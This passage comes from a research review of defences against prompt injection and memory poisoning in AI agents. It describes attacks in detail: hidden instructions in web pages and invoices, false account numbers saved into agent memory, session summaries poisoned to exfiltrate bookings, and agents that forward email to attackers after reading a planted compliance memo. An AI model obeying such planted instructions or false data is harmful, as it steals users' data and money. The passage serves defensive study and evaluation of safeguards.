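ShadowMem's judge never reads the attacker's text directly, but the memory manager does, and it can pass a false claim on to the judge. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving attackers increasing knowledge of the defence. Attackers who knew its design and targeted both the manager and the judge succeeded in 12.5% of cases, up from 8.3%. A stronger attacking program that could read the judge's reasons succeeded in 16.7%, and one that could also read the record succeeded in 25.0%.

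In one of these successes, the user wanted to delete a confidential document and said in advance that an approved copy existed elsewhere. Nothing in the conversation contradicted this, so the memory manager recorded the request as a routine clean-up. Attackers who used injected text still had a 0% success rate, even with access to the record. They couldn't change the user's request, so the detector always had something reliable to compare their instructions with.

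Training the memory manager is one way to address this problem, since the trained manager learned to record suspicious claims of authority as red flags. Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing parts of the detector with fixed checks that don't depend on a model.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) already uses such checks for a different kind of memory, which stores known attack patterns alongside harmless requests that resemble them. A language model writes each entry, but ordinary software rejects entries that have the wrong format, duplicate others or exceed the memory's capacity. When Choi and colleagues poisoned the memory, the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

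But a format check can't show whether a well-formed claim is true. If the dishonest bookkeeper says the director has already approved a payment, the system has to look for the approval in a record the bookkeeper can't write to.

### What the record reveals about users

Better detection usually requires keeping more of what people write. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories whose individual images can look harmless, recommends that providers keep users' inputs in sequence and assess their combined meaning. TurnGate needs full conversations and handles replies that the user never receives.

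ShadowMem keeps far less text, but even a short record can be sensitive. It contains a model's guesses about what a person intends, and in the AgentDojo trace it attributed a stranger's words to the user. An employer who read that record might draw the wrong conclusion about an honest employee.

The record starts empty for each task, so an operator could delete it when the task ends. This would protect users' privacy, but if an attack continued the next day, the detector would have no record of its earlier steps.

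### Work divided among sessions or accounts

Attackers have already spread their manipulation of an AI agent across many sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an agent over many sessions that it was doing authorised security testing. The agent then carried out roughly 80–90% of the intrusion.

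Azarafrooz, of the security company Intrinsec AI, compared three ways to detect such attacks, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately, and the second read the complete log of all sessions. The third read up to 50 entries, chosen because they differed most from what one would expect from the agent's rules. In a harder version of the test, another model reworded suspicious sessions so that each looked innocent on its own.

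| What the detector read | Attacks caught (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on difficult harmless cases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The complete log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A selection of entries | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The complete log was no better than separate sessions, even though the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes this to harmless material obscuring the signs of an attack. A complete log also allows fragments that are harmless separately to combine into an instruction to the detector. Once the log outgrows the context window, an operator will probably drop the oldest entries, where a slow attack began. The samples are too small to rank the methods reliably, but they give some reason to prefer a selective memory to a complete one.

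Linking sessions is harder when an attacker uses several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service can't always tell one attacker from several innocent users. If three accounts each ask one harmless question, the requests look the same whether or not somebody later combines the answers.

The test used 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. With a separate record for each account, even a detector that knew exactly what each request provided stopped no attacks by someone who kept opening new accounts. With one record for everybody, it stopped all of these attacks but also blocked between 22% and 26% of the harmless requests.

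Sun and colleagues suggest several remedies, including payment, rate limits, restricted tools and reliable links between accounts. Stronger identity checks reduce privacy and may exclude some legitimate users, so they also suggest credentials designed to protect privacy.

The mail assistant is an easier case, because the employer issues the accounts and can link one bookkeeper's sessions. If a dishonest bookkeeper splits a large payment into small ones on different days, the payment program can add them up and apply the approval limit to the total, without judging anyone's intentions.

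## Does keeping untrusted text out of working memory stop injected instructions?

Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's working memory stops most injected instructions, but it does much less against false information. A separate copy of the model reads the text first and passes on a few facts, so the agent can avoid reading most of it. A detector, by contrast, has to recognise an attack in text the agent may already have read. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, this separation by itself reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%. A false account number can still get through when the agent has asked for an account number.

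### Does rereading make an injection more effective?

An ordinary agent rereads a planted instruction at every later decision. According to *ClawMMU* (2026), commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex similarly load tool results and summaries of earlier conversations into the text the model sees at each step.

Wen and colleagues looked for signs that this persistence helps attackers. They sorted undefended AgentDojo runs by the number of tool calls and by the round in which the agent first met the planted text. These are the attack success rates:

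| Tool calls | Injection in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | | |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

In four-call tasks, an injection that arrived in the first round was about four times as likely to succeed as one that arrived in the second. That fits persistence, but an early injection also leaves the agent more steps in which to carry it out. The agent has three calls left after the first, and only its answer to write after the fourth. An attack that takes several calls needs those remaining steps even if the agent decides to obey as soon as it reads the injection. The columns probably also contain different tasks, since the user's request affects when the agent reads the planted text.

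The table provides little evidence about the effect of rereading, as a rough calculation shows. If every further call gave the attacker the same independent chance *p*, the success rate after *n* further calls would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In four-call tasks, an injection in round 3 leaves one further call and succeeds 5.88% of the time. At that rate, an injection in round 1, which leaves three further calls, would succeed about 17% of the time, far below the actual 60.53%. In three-call tasks, the same calculation starts from 35% and predicts 58% for an injection in round 1, well above the actual 40.26%. Repeated equal chances therefore can't fully explain these results.

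In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied which tool result contained the injection. Across 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 60% when the injection was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 0% in the fourth and fifth. But the agent often finished before it reached the later injections, and none of the scenarios required more than three tools. Among the runs that reached the injection, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Those samples are too small to show how much the position itself matters.

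*ToolHazard* (2026) also found that injections succeed more often when the agent meets them earlier in a task. But within a single tool result, injections in later fields succeeded more often.

The most direct evidence comes from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step at which the agent first read the injection, then reran the rest several times from that point. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can either act at once or write out its reasoning first. Without the reasoning, the agent took the attacker's action in the same step that it first read the injection in 29% of the hijacked banking runs and 66% of the hijacked Slack runs. In the remaining hijacked runs, it took the action later, with the planted text still in its context.

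However, the later steps seldom changed the outcome. Jia and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes was already settled at first reading:

V = Var(p_s) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

p_s is the probability that the agent obeys the injection when it continues from starting point *s*, and ȳ is the overall share of runs in which it obeys. V is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if all starting points carry the same risk. V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it, so rereading rarely changed the outcome for this model, at least when the model didn't reason first. Outcomes from the same starting point varied more for other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a V of 0.52 even without reasoning.

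Persistence may still be harmful despite these results. Every rerun kept the planted text in the context, so nobody knows how many of the later actions would have happened if the software had deleted it after the first reading. Deletion would also come too late if the agent acted on the text immediately. It is safer if the agent that chooses the actions never reads the raw text.

### How AgentSys separates reading from deciding

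AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues built, borrows an idea from operating systems, which keep each program's memory separate from the others'. A main agent receives the user's request and plans the work. Short-lived workers read whatever the tools return. A tool call goes like this:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares which fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address, and the type of each. It does this before it sees any result, so planted text in that result can't persuade it to ask for more.
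2. The software runs the tool and gives the raw result to a worker, a language model with a fresh context window. The worker also receives the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. The worker looks for the requested values. It can call more tools if it needs to, and each of those calls gets a worker of its own.
4. If a worker proposes a call that could change something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, a validator has to approve it. The validator is another language model. It reads the user's request, the record of calls and the proposed call, but no raw tool results.
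5. If the validator refuses, a sanitiser deletes anything that looks like an instruction from the raw result, and the worker starts again. The sanitiser is a language model too. After a fixed number of retries, the worker gives up and returns a standard error.
6. When the worker succeeds, it returns its values as a JSON object (JSON is a common text format for labelled data). Ordinary software checks the object, adds it to the main agent's context and discards the worker's context.

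In AgentSys, the main agent's context is updated as c_k = c_(k−1) ⊕ (a_k, r_k), where the worker's object r_k replaces the raw result y_k. Each call therefore adds a few values to the context instead of a whole email or web page.

Ordinary software enforces the separation, so no wording in an email can put the raw email into the main agent's context. But how the workers, the validator and the sanitiser handle the text still depends on a model's judgment. The validator also skips calls that only read information, to save time, and never checks calls that the main agent makes itself.

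### What happens to the poisoned invoice

When the bookkeeper asks for this week's payments, the main agent opens the messages and requests the supplier, amount, due date and account number from each. A worker reads the twelfth message, including its hidden instruction.

If the instruction is to forward the inbox to a stranger, the worker may try to obey. The validator compares this action with the bookkeeper's request, which doesn't include forwarding mail, and should refuse it. The sanitiser then removes the instruction without the main agent ever reading it, and the worker tries again to extract the invoice details.

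If the instruction supplies a false account number, the worker may return it. The validator isn't involved because no worker has proposed a suspicious call, and it doesn't check the payment that the main agent then drafts. Only the approved supplier list would catch the false number.

How the assistant opens the messages also matters, because AgentSys creates one worker per tool call, not per document. If the assistant opens the messages one at a time, the worker that reads the twelfth can't change the values that other workers took from the first eleven. But if one call returns all twelve, one worker reads them all, and the poisoned message could affect how it reads the rest.

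### How much does isolation contribute?

Wen and colleagues removed parts of AgentSys and ran each version on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Isolation alone | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
| Isolation and validator | 57.66% | 52.53% | 1.54% |
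| Isolation, with every result sanitised | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| Full system | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Isolation alone prevented about 93% of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent, compared with about 72% for the validator and sanitiser without isolation. Sanitising every result was safer than the full system, but it deleted material that the agent needed, and benign utility fell to 50.85%. The validator helped mainly by limiting sanitising to cases where a worker had tried to do something suspicious.

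The usefulness figures are harder to interpret. Isolation alone lowered benign utility by about seven percentage points, and the full system apparently restored it. Wen and colleagues credit the retries, which let a worker recover after a refusal. But the isolation-only version had no validator and so no refusals, which means retries can't explain why it did worse. Some of the gap may be due to chance.

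The full AgentSys system scored 64.36% against the undefended agent's 63.54% because Wen and colleagues gave AgentDojo's four settings equal weight, although the settings contain different numbers of tasks. When every task counts equally, the undefended agent did better, completing 66 of 97 tasks to AgentSys's 64. AgentSys did better on Slack and travel tasks and worse on banking and workspace tasks. It also completed more of the tasks that took over three calls and fewer of the short ones, which somewhat supports the claim that a shorter context helps an agent stay focused on long tasks.

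Results on six models show how much the benefit depends on the model's own resistance.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentSys | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% | 0.78% | 63.54% | 64.36% |
| GPT-4o | 51.68% | 2.54% | 70.86% | 76.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.90% | 4.08% | 74.49% | 72.68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.11% | 3.45% | 38.15% | 26.40% |
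| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.84% | 1.15% | 86.31% | 84.12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79% | 0.28% | 84.75% | 74.87% |

Isolation seems clearly worthwhile for GPT-4o, since it made the agent both safer and more useful. GPT-5.1, the newest of the six models, already resisted most of these attacks. Isolation lowered its attack success rate by about 3.5 points and its benign utility by almost 10. An operator might accept that trade-off for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that only looks up opening hours.

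The workspace setting, which includes email, calendar and files, most closely matches the mail assistant. In that setting, benign utility fell on four of the six models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it fell from 95.0% to 72.5%.

### What can still get through

The rule Wen and colleagues specify for checking the worker's answer accepts any object that parses as JSON. They call the returned values "schema-validated", but the rule does not compare them with the fields the main agent declared. A worker could therefore add an extra field, or return a paragraph where the main agent expected a number, and the object would still pass. Ordinary software could close this gap by also checking the fields' names and types.

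An attacker could still put an instruction in a field that is supposed to contain text, for example after a supplier's name, and the whole string would be valid. When Wen and colleagues tested attackers who knew about this channel, the attack success rate rose but stayed low. The main agent also keeps the string in its context for the rest of the task, so a small amount of untrusted text persists.

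*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) bans free text from the output of the model that reads untrusted material. The model can return several values at once, but each must be one of a few permitted data types. Under such a rule, the model could return an amount as a number, and it might have to choose the supplier from a list the company already holds. It couldn't pass on a supplier's explanation of why a delivery was late, because that is free text.

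Some tasks need that kind of text. A bookkeeper who asks "why is this supplier unhappy with us?" doesn't know in advance whether the answer concerns a late payment, a damaged delivery or a rude email. The main agent has to declare its fields before it sees the messages. It may miss the answer if it requests too little, but a general field such as "notes" gives an attacker more room to insert instructions.

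*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a simpler relative of AgentSys with similar limits. Before a tool call, the model states what data the call should return, in what format, and what values would make sense. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120. The model then extracts data that fits this description, and the agent receives the extract instead of the raw result. On the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 26.45% to 4.53%, while benign utility fell from 61.86% to 54.64%.

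Yu and colleagues found that extraction may not remove an injection when the agent needs a long passage, for instance to summarise an email. They added a second check, which runs the text through a model to test whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the system removes the part responsible. With both steps, the attack success rate fell to 0.53%, but benign utility also fell, to 48.45%. Neither step is designed to catch a false value, such as a wrong address for a doctor the user wants to pay.

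False values may now be a more serious problem than planted instructions, which newer models have become much better at ignoring. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks that disguise an outsider's data as something the agent trusts, such as the identity of a message's sender. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and disguised data 49.1%.

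Isolation helped with the disguised data, but not nearly enough. In one design that Choi and colleagues tested, a model without tools read the untrusted text and stored its findings for the model that chose the actions. Disguised data still succeeded in 25.0% of cases because it misled the model that read it. They didn't test AgentSys, but its workers also have to decide which parts of an untrusted document are true, and keeping their context separate doesn't help them do that.

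### Removing the user's own words

AgentSys protects the main agent from outside text but keeps the user's request in that agent's context throughout, which makes sense when the user is honest. For cases where the user tries to manipulate the model directly, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes context minimisation, in which the software removes the user's prompt once the model has translated it into a query.

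Their example is a car dealer's chatbot. A customer asks for a quote and tries to talk the chatbot into a huge discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the context. The model then writes its reply from the query and the results, without the customer's argument for a discount.

Context minimisation removes a message as soon as the system has taken what it needs from it. A sliding window would keep the latest message, which often contains the harmful request. If a dishonest bookkeeper writes three paragraphs about why an approval limit doesn't apply, the system could extract the supplier, amount and date and pass only those to the next step.

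But the model that does the translating still reads everything, so the user can try to influence the query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. If it only displays passages from the leaflet, a user can't make it invent medical advice, but might still get it to leave out a relevant passage, such as a warning about who shouldn't take the drug.

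Another case in the paper is a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and then explains the answer to the patient. Removing the patient's original message still leaves the summary in the context, and it may contain some of the patient's instructions. A stricter version removes the summary as well. The final explanation then depends only on the trusted answer, but the chatbot can no longer adapt it to what the patient said. A third option is to record the symptoms in a fixed form with no open text fields, which works as long as the symptoms fit the form.

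The same trade-off would limit a general assistant. It could interpret a follow-up question such as "what about the cheaper one?" only if it had kept the earlier exchange or the right details from it.

### Reading documents one at a time

The other simple design, map-reduce, gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools (the "map" step), then combines the answers (the "reduce" step). The separation keeps one document from affecting how the system reads another.

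Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction in a single malicious file could lead it to collect confidential documents as well. In the map-reduce version, a separate model instance reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same by sending a real one.

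The step that combines the readers' answers also needs protection. Ordinary software can do the combining if a single bad answer can't distort its result too much. Alternatively, a language model with tools can do it if software first checks that the readers' answers can't contain instructions, for example by accepting only a number. Without such a check, an injection could pass from a reader's answer into the model that takes the actions.

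A document can still misrepresent itself. In a system that screens job applications, a hidden instruction in one CV might get that candidate a higher score, but it can't make the system reject everyone who worked for a rival company. In a system that compares products, a review with an injected instruction can claim every good quality on the list. An honest-looking fake review could do the same, so the injection gains the attacker very little.

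Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support both designs by reasoning through case studies but report no attack success rates for either. Their reasoning is fairly convincing for map-reduce with yes-or-no answers, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. The mail assistant could safely use this design to sort invoices from other mail.

Preparing the payments is harder because each reader would have to return an account number, and the reader of the poisoned invoice could still return the attacker's. Other requests are harder to divide among separate readers. If the bookkeeper wants to know whether two letters from a supplier contradict each other, separate readers can report only on the points that somebody thought to ask about. One model has to read both letters to find an unexpected contradiction.

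## How can memory that lasts between sessions be limited?

Developers can go without stored memory, delete it sooner, separate it by user and task, or check notes when an agent saves or retrieves them. Going without it is the only sure way to stop a saved falsehood from reaching a later session, but the agent also loses useful information. In tests, small filters that judged a note by its wording often failed. Software did much better when it could compare a note with a record that outsiders can't write to, but such records cover only part of what an agent needs to remember.

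### How a false note outlives its session

Suppose the twelfth invoice email falsely states that a supplier has changed banks. The bookkeeper asks only for a summary that day, so no money moves. The false account number can still cause a loss later:

1. Write: the assistant saves the new account number as a detail worth remembering.
2. Summarise: when the session ends, a model condenses the notes into one line about the supplier, which no longer mentions the email.
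3. Keep: the line stays in storage after the software has cleared the context window.
4. Retrieve: three weeks later, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice from the same supplier, and the software loads the line.
5. Act: the assistant drafts a payment to the attacker's account.

Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Ending the first session doesn't help, because the note is stored outside working memory. The later session contains an honest request and a genuine invoice, so a detector that reads only those finds nothing suspicious. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says the agent may act on the planted fact in "a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with" (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

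Keeping the raw email out of working memory wouldn't prevent this either, since the assistant could still receive the false account number and save it.

### What researchers have found in real products

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated memory poisoning on Amazon Bedrock Agents in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. On Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, a model summarises each session when it ends, and later sessions load the summary into the part of the prompt that contains the system's instructions. Developers can keep the summaries for up to 365 days.

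The team built a travel assistant and had a user ask it to read a web page that contained hidden text. The assistant's reply looked normal, because the hidden text targeted the model that would later summarise the session. That model copied the attacker's instructions into the summary. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker.

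Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts and left Bedrock Guardrails, the platform's optional filters, switched off. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails with the prompt-attack setting. Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in protections can mitigate this attack, and it didn't consider the problem a flaw in Bedrock. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a minimally protected agent, but not how often it would succeed. A filter also has to check the content of the web page, because the user typed only a link and the harmful text was on the page.

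Some companies already use memory poisoning for marketing. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that contained hidden instructions for the visitor's assistant, for example to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted over 50 of these instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

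### Where each limit acts

| Limit | Stage | Effect on the false bank note | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored memory | Write | The assistant can't save it | Users have to repeat their preferences |
| Expiry | Keep | It disappears after a set time | Useful notes disappear too |
| Deletion | Keep | It disappears once someone finds it | Someone has to find every copy |
| Separation by user | Keep, retrieve | Only one bookkeeper's assistant loads it | Colleagues can't share useful notes |
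| Separation by task | Retrieve | The payment task doesn't load notes from reading mail | Users have to teach the assistant some things twice |
| Checks on writing | Write, summarise | A filter or a reviewer may reject it | Delays, wrong rejections and review work |
| Records of origin | Write, retrieve | Software can refuse an account number from an outside sender | Summaries have to keep track of their sources |
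| Checks on retrieval | Retrieve | A filter may remove it before the assistant reads it | The system repeats the check at every use |

### Saving less, and for less time

An assistant without stored memory can still reopen the poisoned email, but the email is then in its context when it drafts the payment, so a detector can examine the email itself.

Expiry limits how many later tasks a false note can affect. One wrong account number could affect 52 weekly payment runs with a 365-day limit, but only two with a 14-day limit. This only works if the agent doesn't save the note again. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a false rule in a collection of company documents and then gave agents unrelated work. In 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, the agent searched the collection again during that work, so it could have come across the planted text a second time.

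Planted material is hard to delete because agents make duplicates. Four of the nine models in the same experiment saved the planted material under more than one label in at least 37 of 40 undefended runs. One of them stored the false rule in one note and the attacker's address in another, so deleting the rule would have left the address behind. Leong concludes that operators have to clear the whole memory or check every note in it.

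### Keeping users and tasks apart

In Unit 42's demonstration, each user had a separate memory, which didn't protect the user who asked about the malicious page but kept the attack from affecting anyone else.

This separation works only if the permissions are set correctly. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes an April 2026 finding by Unit 42 about AgentCore, Amazon's newer platform for agents. Its starter toolkit automatically created permissions that let any agent in a customer's account read and poison every other agent's memory. Amazon answered that these automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". Customers who start with the toolkit therefore have to replace its default permissions before relying on separation.

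Separating memory by task can protect a single user from their own assistant's mistakes. If a mail assistant keeps its notes from reading email apart from its notes about payments, a payment session never loads a false account number from an email. But it also won't load a supplier's genuine warning that next month's invoice will be late.

### Checking what goes in and where it came from

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends checking everything that enters memory, whether it comes from users, tool results, messages from other agents, or the step that merges or summarises older notes. Ordinary software first rejects entries with the wrong format or length. A filter then looks for injections and forbidden content, and a further check tests whether the entry fits the current task. Doubtful entries are held until a person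 reviews them. Under the guidance, the customer is responsible for these checks and AWS for the underlying infrastructure.

A false account number might pass all the automatic checks, since saving a supplier's bank details fits the task of handling invoices. A human reviewer could catch it if they contact the supplier instead of just reading the note.

Labelling each stored note with its source lets software restrict how the note is used. If the labels show whether a note came from the bookkeeper, the company's supplier list or an outside email, the payment program can refuse account numbers from email. Summaries of these notes need labels too. When a model merges the bookkeeper's words with a stranger's, the safe choice is to label the whole summary as the stranger's, although this makes some good notes unusable for payments.

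Cryptographic signatures can show which program wrote a note, but not whether the note is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested signatures against an attacker who had taken over a plugin with permission to write to memory. The forged notes carried valid signatures, and the attack succeeded as often as it did with no defence.

### Do filters and prompts stop a planted rule?

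Leong's main experiment compared six defences against the same planted rule. The rule appeared in a memo that looked like a compliance policy and required the agent to send copies of outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled. Each run had four sessions:

1. The user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it finds.
2. The agent does unrelated work.
3. The agent does more unrelated work.
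4. The user asks for a project status email.

The software wiped the conversation between sessions but kept the agent's memory and the document collection. An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent an email to the attacker, or sent the confidential project document to someone else without authorisation. Leong tested nine open-weight models under seven conditions (the six defences and no defence). In each condition, each model ran 40 times with the attack and 40 times without it, for 5,040 runs in total.

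| Defence | What it does | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Two input filters | Check the user's request | 88.9% each | 100% each |
| Retrieval classifier | Scores each document the agent retrieves | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval judge | Has a small language model assess each document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds four security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
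| Recall tool removed | Stops the agent from reading the notes it has saved | 11.1% | 0% |

The last column leaves out two models whose results changed when Leong repeated some of the tests later.

The input filters failed because they checked only the user's request, which was harmless, so a better filter in the same place would have failed too.

The retrieval classifier did read the memo but didn't remove it in any of 360 runs. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, 48 for training and 12 for testing, so its failure is weak evidence about better filters. The small judge and a larger one with 7 billion parameters also missed the memo. Three much more capable models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) flagged the memo in all 50 trials and never flagged a harmless document. Every trial used the same memo, and the models weren't protecting a working agent, but the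 result suggests that retrieval filtering can work if the operator pays for a strong model.

Prompt hardening added an instruction never to email an address that the user hadn't provided in the current session. Seven models broke this rule in every run. The improvement from 88.6% to 77.8% came entirely from one of the models with unstable results. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 obeyed a ban on following remembered email rules in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini ignored it in all 50. Such a rule may therefore be worth adding, but operators would have to test it on the exact model they use.

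Removing the recall tool is an enforced rule, and it stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. The ninth couldn't read the rule saved in memory, so it searched the company documents and found the original memo. That result didn't repeat, but three models that Leong tested on Amazon's servers did the same thing, sending the email in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs. GPT-5.1 also sent it in 74 of 99 runs, and in none of 285 when Leong removed document search as well.

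The experiment doesn't measure how much less useful an agent becomes without recall, because the status email didn't require any memory. If users expect an assistant to remember things, removing recall would be nearly as bad for them as removing memory entirely. Leong also tried a milder version, which lets the agent recall notes but removes unapproved email addresses and forwarding instructions from them. This reduced attack success from 100% to 0% on three models. However, an attacker could get past the filter by disguising an address, and the filter doesn't check what the agent finds through document search.

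These results come from one set of planted text and from models that Leong chose because they were vulnerable. Nearly every combination of model and defence failed either every time or never, so the 5,040 runs provide far less evidence than 5,040 independent runs would.

### Why storing a rule and acting on it need separate tests

The nine open-weight models saved something in every attack run, so the main experiment measured only whether they acted on it later. In general, an attack success rate combines both events. If S means that memory contains the attacker's rule and A means that the agent carries it out, then:

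P(A) = P(S) × P(A | S) + P(not S) × P(A | not S)

Checking what an agent writes to memory lowers P(S), the probability that it stores a harmful rule. Checking what it retrieves lowers P(A | S), the probability that it acts on the rule once stored. P(A | not S) covers agents that follow the rule straight from the document without storing it. A low P(A) might mean that memory is clean or that it contains a harmful rule no task has triggered yet.

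Leong's tests of 29 hosted models in October 2026 include clear examples of the second case. At first, the user asked only for a draft of the status email, and three models stored the attacker's address in most runs but never sent anything to it. In a follow-up, the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email.

| Model | Attacker's address in memory (draft test) | Sent to attacker when asked for a draft | Sent to attacker when asked to send |
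|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

The three models had hardly sent any email, so their zeros were not evidence of resistance. For GPT-5.4, P(A | S) rose from 0 to 1 when the user's request changed.

The content of what a model saves also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. In the follow-up runs, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where memory contained a plain forwarding instruction, and in none of the 23 where it contained a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no attacker address. The sample is small, but it suggests that testers should read the saved text and not just count how often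 the agent saves something.

A bug in an earlier version of the study illustrates the same point. The memory tool saved each note's label but not its content. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in none of the ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. Reading the stored notes between sessions would have shown that they contained no rule for the model to follow.

### Comparing each memory with the user's request

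The filter that Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, developed checks memories when the agent retrieves them. It looks for memories that pull the agent away from what the user first asked for. At each step, the agent retrieves five memories, and MIND processes each one as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's first request, and MIND takes the model's internal representation of it, a list of 4,096 numbers.
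2. MIND does the same for the agent's work so far with the retrieved memory added.
3. A small trained network compresses the two lists into 64 numbers.
4. A classifier accepts or rejects the memory, and the agent sees only accepted ones.

The compression is meant to discard irrelevant and repeated detail while keeping what reveals whether a memory is poisoned. It is trained to minimise I(Z; X) − α·I(Z; Y), where X is the original input, Z is the compressed version, and Y is the correct label, harmless or poisoned. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The classifier rejects a memory if it crosses any of the K boundaries, meaning that z·w_k ≥ t_k for at least one k.

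Liu and colleagues tested MIND with four models on multi-step reasoning questions, after an attacker placed poisoned records in memory. On average, the share of retrievals that returned a poisoned memory fell from 46.72% to 19.57%. The share of those memories that influenced the agent fell from 72.83% to 33.87%.

The benefit is less clear in the agents' final answers. Averaged over the four models, the defence reduced the share of wrong answers from 55.9% to 31.3%, but three of the competing defences reduced it to between 31.6% and 31.8%. One of these simply removes text that a language model scores as statistically unusual. Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary mistakes, which might hide a difference between the defences.

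In another test, attackers had no direct access to memory and tried to plant records by asking questions as ordinary users. MIND also checked writes in this test, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 49.74% to 4.33%. A competing monitor that reads the sequence of user requests reduced it further, to about 0.5%, though agents using it gave wrong answers slightly more often.

MIND adds fairly little running time. It added two to five seconds per reasoning task on three of the four models, and the fourth finished faster with it.

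About one retrieval in five still returned a poisoned memory, and Liu and colleagues didn't test attackers who tailored their records to MIND. The filter is also unlikely to catch a false account number when the assistant is asked to pay a supplier, because it looks for memories that depart from the request and the number fits it.

### Comparing a memory with what really happened

An attacker might plant a false memory about the agent's own past actions, such as a note that it has already validated a source, so that it skips the validation. Rahman and Kim's Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM) keeps a separate log of the safety steps the system has actually carried out, instead of trying to judge whether such a note looks genuine. Only the trusted software that performs those steps can add to the log.

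When the agent proposes to skip a step, PoEM looks for a log entry with the same step and the same subject, such as validating a particular source. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the software carries the step out. Each entry also contains a code that makes tampering visible:

m_i = HMAC_k(a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ m_(i−1))

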